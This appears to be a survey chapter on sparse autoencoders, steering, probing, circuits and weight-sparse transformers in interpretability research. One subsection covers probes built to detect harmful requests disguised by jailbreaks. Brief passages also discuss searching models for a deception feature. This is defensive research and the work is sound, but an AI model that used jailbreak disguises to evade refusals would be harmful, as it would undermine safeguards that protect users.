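The way a test selects its examples can also reveal the correct answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents. The passages that activate a latent are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation. For 500 latents from GPT-2, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, gave an accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges reached 0.838.

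The stored tests don't record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating passages, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and its advantage over the judges was no longer statistically significant. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their reconstructed positions, still reached 0.969.

The judges may not use this shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev on ordinary passages cut at random points, which removes the clue from the middle token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The descriptions therefore contain information about when latents are active, but a high score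 on the original tests doesn't show how much.

### Baselines, stability and usefulness

Better comparisons can address many of these results. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A score of 0.90 is much stronger evidence if the best baseline scores 0.60 than if it scores 0.88.

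Training can also make latents more stable. Besides the L1 penalty and longer training, Paulo and Belrose cite Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. But stability alone is a poor goal, since PCA finds the same directions every time and most of those it finds in photographs are hard to interpret. Using the same seed for every SAE can also make latents match for reasons unrelated to the model.

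Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one practical way of dividing up the activations. This is reasonable when the goal is to find a latent that detects French text, because a direct test can show whether it works. But it doesn't help to show that a model has no feature for deception. If a third of an SAE's latents appear in only one run out of nine, failing to find a deception latent in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

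## Tests by prediction, steering and ablation

Researchers can test whether a sparse dictionary is useful without knowing a model's true features. If latents match concepts that the model uses, they should help people detect those concepts in the activations or change the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure what the dictionary adds by comparing it with simpler tools for both tasks. It is harder to tell whether the model itself relies on a latent.

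### Detecting a known concept

The standard way to detect a concept is with a linear probe on the raw activations. Expansion can add little separability there, but SAE latents might reduce overfitting. If a few latents represent the concept, a probe restricted to them has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in its training examples. This should matter most when examples are scarce or unreliable.

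In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They mainly studied the language model Gemma 2 9B, using its activations at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

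To avoid crediting a method for winning by chance, the researchers simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

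With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. When up to half the training labels were wrong, validation scores were unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

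It also generally did better on eight tasks whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one of them, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

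An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent for last-token SAE probes. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which early gains for SAEs disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

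An SAE's latents may be correct even if they predict less accurately than a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probing. The results are stronger evidence against using SAEs for prediction than against the existence of the features.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In a similar test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used jailbreaks and alarming but harmless prompts that were absent from the training data.

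Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE discarded relevant information. Using too few latents cannot explain the result, because such a probe can draw on every active latent.

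The SAE did help the team check the data. It quickly revealed formatting differences, such as closing brackets, that gave away which collection a prompt came from. The team removed these clues before the comparison, which may have helped the raw probes too. The experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, although they kept SAEs as a tool.

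### Steering towards a concept

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. The simplest method adds a fixed vector αw to an activation h, where w is a direction associated with the desired concept and α sets the strength. One way to find w is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. With an SAE, w can be the atom of a latent whose description fits the concept.

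*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with prompting and finetuning on two sizes of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE latents. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with a 0 on any rating scored 0 overall. This penalises steering that is strong enough to produce the concept but ruins the text.

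Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at steering and at detecting concepts. A new method that learns a single direction from labelled examples was competitive on both tasks, so not every method that edits activations shared the SAEs' weakness.

Wrong descriptions of latents can put SAEs at a disadvantage, even though every concept came from a latent's description, which would seem to favour SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who used it to make a model write about researchers would fail, even if the latent worked perfectly for steering the model towards Italy. The rival methods avoided this problem by learning from labelled examples of the desired concept.

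*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, once a supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents. This suggests that SAEs did poorly in AxBench partly because the latents were badly chosen or described. But the procedure needs labelled examples of the concept, and difference-in-means needs nothing else, so SAEs lose much of their advantage. The paper also found that very sparse codes might not be necessary for successful steering.

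### Why an edit must keep the reconstruction error

An activation h is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error e:

h = b + Dz + e

Here z is the code and b is a constant vector. If an experimenter changes the code to z′ and gives the model the new reconstruction, b + Dz′, the edit also deletes e. Deleting e can by itself do a lot of damage, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction test on a small model.

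For example, suppose that a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 75 per cent with an unedited reconstruction, and 70 per cent when the experimenter also turns off one latent. Comparing the first and last figures would suggest that the latent is worth 20 points, although 15 of them come from the reconstruction. Adding the error back solves this problem:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

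If z′ equals z, the activation is unchanged, so any effect comes from the intended edit. However, the error e may still contain information about the concept. For instance, turning off every latent for French might leave enough information in e for the model to keep writing French.

This form of editing also clarifies a comparison by Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, a test of whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. The test has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

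| Method | Right language | Relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on raw activations | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE codes | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The SAE version failed mainly because the model did not switch language. The SAE version kept the reconstruction error, so deleting that error cannot explain the gap.

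The equation points to another possible cause. Let Δz be the difference between the average codes for two languages, and Δh and Δe the differences between their average activations and errors. The SAE edit adds a multiple of DΔz, and because h = b + Dz + e,

DΔz = Δh − Δe

When both are computed at the same layer and on the same text, the SAE direction differs from the raw direction only by the part of the language difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the SAE's training data may not have covered all the languages well. The SAE direction's combined score was 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese.

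However, the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The raw method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25, and trained SAEs were available for only five layers. The reported strength for the SAE method is 15 in the text but 5 in a table. A strength of 5 applied to the codes may not change the activations as much as a strength of 5 applied directly to the activations. The result is good evidence for preferring the raw method as tested, but it doesn't show how much of the 42-point gap comes from the dictionary.

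Nor does it settle the comparison with prompting. On a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, an English instruction scored 90.2 and raw difference-in-means 83.1.

### Edits that work by the wrong route

Even a successful edit with the error restored may not reveal how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a direction can create a route to the output that the unedited model does not use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation of three numbers. The later layers compute h₂ + h₃ and ignore h₁. Two inputs, A and B, give these activations:

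| Activation | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after the edit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the unedited model, only h₃ causes the outputs to differ. Suppose an experimenter finds the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which also distinguishes A from B. Copying A's value along v into B adds v(v·(h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0) to h_B. The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if v carried the information that the model uses.

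But v reads its information from h₁, which later layers don't use, and writes it into h₂, which is normally inactive for these inputs. h₃, which normally determines the output, never changes. Testing the components separately exposes the mistake, because copying h₁ or h₂ alone from A into B leaves the output at 0, while copying h₃ alone changes it to 1.

An SAE latent with such a direction could have a good description and a reliable effect but play no part in the model's normal computation. It might still be useful for steering. Ablation can also make a latent that the model uses look unused, because turning it off may have no effect if another route carries the same information.

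Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further controls, including edits of the same size in random directions and replacement values that occur naturally. An edited activation may not resemble anything the model would produce by itself, even when the edit keeps the reconstruction error.

### Circuits made of latents

The best evidence that models use some latents comes from studies that trace how latents at different layers affect one another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues estimated every latent's effect on a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and kept the most important latents as a circuit. They treated the reconstruction errors as separate parts of the circuit. They then ablated everything outside the circuit to test whether it could still do the task.

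In Pythia-70M, circuits with about 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Latents therefore described this behaviour far more compactly than neurons did. However, removing the errors in the residual stream sharply reduced performance, so the circuit depended on information that the latents did not capture.

Marks and colleagues also used the latents to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A person then read the descriptions of the latents that influenced the classifier and removed those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from about 62 to 88 per cent. The method did not require balanced training examples, which an ordinary probe would need to separate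 profession from gender. Kantamneni and colleagues caution, however, that favourable studies like this one examine a single example in detail, and that their baselines vary in rigour.

Transcoders make it easier to trace a path through a layer. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder instead takes a layer's input and predicts its output, using a wide hidden layer with few active units. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda developed this approach in 2024 for the blocks of neurons between a transformer's attention layers. If normalisation is held fixed, the direct effect of an earlier latent i on a later latent j is

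aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its outgoing vector and eⱼ contains the incoming weights of latent j. The part in brackets comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input. But a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without computing it in the same way as the layer's own neurons.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built attribution graphs, which map how latents influence each other on one prompt. They used transcoders whose latents can write to several later layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the answer changed to Sacramento.

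This confirms an intermediate step that the graph predicted, which is much stronger evidence than a matching description. A single swap cannot rule out an effect like the one Makelov and colleagues identified, although the graph gives independent reason to expect this route. Coverage is a larger limitation, since the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also include error terms with no interpretation, and they take the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining how the model computed them. Some researchers therefore train models with sparse weights to make circuits easier to find without a separate dictionary.

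### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Tests of usefulness can also guide the design of better SAEs, provided that they measure quality consistently. SAEBench, a collection of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, has become the standard for this purpose. Besides automated interpretability, it includes sparse probing, which uses only a few latents, and an editing test called RAVEL. Both resemble tests in Korznikov and colleagues' randomised controls. Two further tests rely on ablation:

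- Spurious correlation removal, based on Marks and colleagues' experiment, trains a biased probe and measures how much of the bias disappears when certain latents are off.
- Targeted probe perturbation checks whether turning off latents for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first ran the tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs would need to be in a single run before the difference was reliable:

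| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the necessary difference is almost as large as the score. With 500 latents, scores on this test and on spurious correlation removal also fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made them worse. In synthetic data with known features, SAEs that matched the features less well scored higher on spurious correlation removal with many latents. Chanin concludes that neither test should be used to evaluate SAEs.

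The most reliable test was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. But small design changes were hard to detect even with this test. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and the variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

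Despite these findings, the evidence that SAEs lose to ordinary probes still stands, because probing was the most reliable part of the suite. But the findings make it harder to tell whether newer designs are improving. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant.

### Discovering unknown concepts

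Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Most of the negative results fit this view. Someone who can collect examples of harmful requests or German text already knows what to look for and can fit a direction to those examples. An SAE learns its latents before anyone has chosen a concept, so it might reveal one that nobody thought to label.

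Kantamneni and colleagues give an example from CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent activated on ungrammatical text, but its AUC on the official labels was only 0.76. The team read sentences where the latent and the labels differed, and many of those labelled grammatical appeared to contain errors. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences. The majority verdict differed from the official label for 25 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent in an earlier check by native speakers.

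On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority verdict of three language models more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and the probe did much better than logistic regression on the raw activations. The latent was learned without CoLA's labels, so it had not learned to reproduce their mistakes. But its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as that of logistic regression, so it must have done worse on the undisputed ones. The language models' verdicts are also an imperfect standard.

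Logistic regression could have led to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that it classified as ungrammatical but the dataset labeled grammatical, and most of those also contained errors. Similarly, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that the probe relied on punctuation too.

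In both cases, the team used the SAE first and tried the simpler method afterwards, when they already knew what it should find, so we can't tell which method would have found the problem sooner. SAEs have a practical advantage here because websites such as Neuronpedia already describe their latents. SAEs can also divide a difference between two sets of texts into several parts, while a probe gives only one direction. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found their formatting clues without an SAE, given more time.

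Both datasets also came with labels, which the ordinary probe could be trained on. The argument for discovery is strongest when there are no labels and no hypothesis, which these examples do not test. A fair test would give separate teams the same unexplained data and amount of time, then count how many of each team's findings were confirmed by an independent check.

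## Networks trained to be sparse from the start

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an already trained network, so researchers then have to check whether the network uses the SAE's latents. They can instead constrain the network during training so that its own units are easier to interpret. The network computes with these units, so they can't be artifacts of a second model, although people can still misread them.

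A network can be trained to have sparse activations, so that few units are active for any one input, or sparse weights, so that each unit is connected to few others. Leo Gao of OpenAI draws this distinction in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Units that are rarely active can still be connected to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how one affects another.

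Sparse activations discourage superposition because a feature spread over several neurons takes up more of the limited number that can be active. If only eight neurons in a layer can be active at once, a feature spread over four of them uses half the limit, while a feature with its own neuron uses an eighth.

Sparse weights discourage superposition by removing the connections that overlapping directions need. The toy model that stored five features in two hidden units as a pentagon needs at least nine of its ten weights to be non-zero. If each feature could have only one non-zero weight, every direction would lie along an axis. Two units could then store four features as two opposite pairs, but a fifth would have to share a direction with another feature. Sparse weights therefore limit superposition without ruling it out, since each unit would still represent two features, one with positive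 values and one with negative values.

### Early networks with sparse activations

In 2020, Kim and colleagues compared a network trained by sparse coding with a matching convolutional autoencoder, which applies the same small filters across an image. They reported that the sparse network's atoms and activations were easier to interpret. Both networks only had to reproduce their input, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much sparsity would reduce a network's performance on a harder task.

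Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's neurons to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, giving larger numbers much larger shares. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same magnitude, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

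Members of the team then looked at the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In a model with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent.

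SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this penalty, but probably also brought back some superposition. Normalisation rescales the whole layer's output, so it can enlarge features that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues inspected activations before this step, where such features are small and easy to overlook. They concluded that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others. They later lost confidence in their test too, because a neuron's strongest activations don't show whether its weaker ones have the same meaning.

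*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds a codebook, a large set of learned vectors, to each layer of a trained transformer. The codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the k vectors most similar to it, and the whole network is then trained further to adapt to this restriction. Each vector is either on or off, so there are no weak activations, and a vector's strength cannot carry hidden information.

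They first tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. In a model with one active vector per codebook, single codebook vectors identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. A linear probe on all the neurons might have done much better than one neuron, so this result is stronger evidence that codebooks make states easier to read than that they make states easier to separate. Replacing one state's vector with another's in several layers also made the network predict as if the machine were in the second state.

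That model was easier to interpret but much less accurate than the original network. Only 64 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the original. With 128 active vectors per codebook, this rose to 96 per cent. On Wikipedia text, a model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7 per cent with eight active vectors in each attention codebook. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters was as accurate as the larger model with codebooks.

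### Holding weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described language models with mostly zero weights. They trained small transformers on Python code with an otherwise fairly standard method:

1. An ordinary optimiser updates all the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, the algorithm keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
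3. The fraction it keeps starts at 100 per cent and usually falls to its target over the first half of training.

The optimiser still computes updates for the weights at zero, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Gao and colleagues also limit activations, allowing a quarter of them to be non-zero in most parts of the network.

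They measured a model's legibility by how few of its parts were enough to do a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. They define a node as a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream, and an edge as a non-zero weight between two nodes.

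To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. Turning a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch that can only be on or off has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substituted the slope of a smooth curve. The target loss was normally 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent.

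Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

### Two circuits that people can follow

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double. Another represents both kinds, with positive values for double marks and negative values for single ones.

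An attention head in a later layer then copies this sign to the end of the string. Attention averages values from earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose key matches the current token's query. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant. For example, if the match score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens, the opening mark gets 94 per cent of the weight. The head's output is then close to +1 or −1, and its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

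The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges in the whole model, including the nine in the circuit. A researcher might therefore be able to find the circuit by following the model's connections, without starting from a task. Some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The full sparse model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in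 an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make mistakes, as expected from the circuit.

These correct predictions are better evidence than small size alone. But the team chose the three circuits it studied closely because they looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. This circuit would therefore be hard to find without a task to guide the search.

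### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Pruning can also find a circuit that solves a task in a way the full model doesn't. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for predicting "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes.

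A second test used sentences with two people, where the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by producing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. This shortcut always gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the pruned circuits averaged close to zero. Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned and full models.

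Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models the resulting circuit for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes. Drori stresses that these results are evidence of a problem with the pruning method, not with sparse training itself. They also weaken the 16-fold figure as a measure of legibility, since it comes from circuits that the algorithm selected for being small.

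Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time, so they don't have to choose a task. They remove a weight, find the text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. In separate tests, they then restore the weight only where the rule applies and only where it doesn't.

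Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring the weight only where its rule applies reduces the increase to 2, while restoring it only in the remaining text reduces the increase to 9. The rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect and the remaining text for 10 per cent, so the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A weight passes if its rule reliably scores at least 0.75 on new text and applies to no more than half the tokens.

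By this standard, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a good description. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model that Drori had trained, 1.5 per cent for a dense model with the same architecture and training text, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because the others were trained on different data. Weights in the sparse model were several times as likely to have a simple description as those in the dense model, but most still had none.

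### The price of legibility

Gao and colleagues found that keeping fewer weights makes circuits smaller but next-token predictions worse. When they made a model wider but kept the same number of non-zero weights, both its predictions and its legibility improved. In a wider model, each unit has fewer weights on average. For example, a million weights is 1,000 per unit across 1,000 units, but 100 per unit across 10,000. There are also more possible connections to select from during training. Similarly, in the cerebellum model, a wider layer helped most when each unit had few inputs.

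However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for block multiplication have about 16 times the throughput of the general-purpose ones. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters as a challenge.

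Sparse activations may be cheaper. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and how many could be active. They scored interpretability by how well GPT-4o-mini could use a description of a neuron to recognise text that activates it:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Interpretability score |
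|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The last two rows separate the effect of sparsity from that of width, which the studies of word vectors did not do. Width alone raised the score by about 0.1, and sparsity at the same width raised it by another 0.2. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss. But all the baselines were trained dense models, and SAEs on random transformers can also score well. An untrained network with the same limit on active neurons would show how much of the score depends on learning.

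Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) K^(−0.015), where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 would require only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues hope this relationship will hold for larger models, but they have tested it only on simple stories.

### Adding sparsity to part of a model

Making only one part of a network sparse may reduce performance less than making all of it sparse. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) does this for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for matching pictures and captions. It expands these vectors and makes them sparse during training, whereas an SAE would do this after training. The paper reports competitive performance and features that apply to both images and text, while most SAEs for CLIP use only its image encoder.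 It also reports that changing these features can steer a model that answers questions about images. Only the vectors the encoders produce are sparse, so this doesn't make the computation inside the encoders easy to trace.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead makes the attention of an already trained transformer sparse, and reports no increase in the model's original training loss. The paper leaves open whether training for sparsity from the start would produce simpler circuits.

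### From small sparse models to dense ones

Small sparse models could still help researchers understand large dense ones if both compute in similar ways. Korznikov and colleagues tested one part of this idea by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron represented a mixture of features, with about 150 sparse neurons accounting for 80 per cent of its associations. One dense neuron combined features for body parts, verbs, time expressions and the word "again". The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing. But the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, so the experiment can't show that ordinary dense networks also approximate larger sparse ones.

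The same model can be used to test SAEs, because each output of a sparse layer is exactly a weighted sum of eight known vectors. An SAE with the correct number of latents and active units did not recover these vectors well: the average similarity between a true vector and the closest learned atom was only 0.465. The average was 0.709 for a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input. The SAE therefore did poorly on natural language even though its assumption of sparse, linear features was true.

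Gao and colleagues made a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each attention or neuron layer, a "bridge" translates activations between the two models. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents must also work as the sparse model's activations. Training penalises errors in the translation and in predictions whose computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

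They used the bridges to test whether changing a readable unit had the expected effect in the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose sharply. A similar edit to a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

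Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. They show that some interpretable directions in a sparse model can control a dense one, but not that the dense model computes those features through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model in this way. They propose either building sparse models up to about GPT-3's ability and looking for recurring mechanisms in them, or training bridges only on narrow, important behaviours such as deception.
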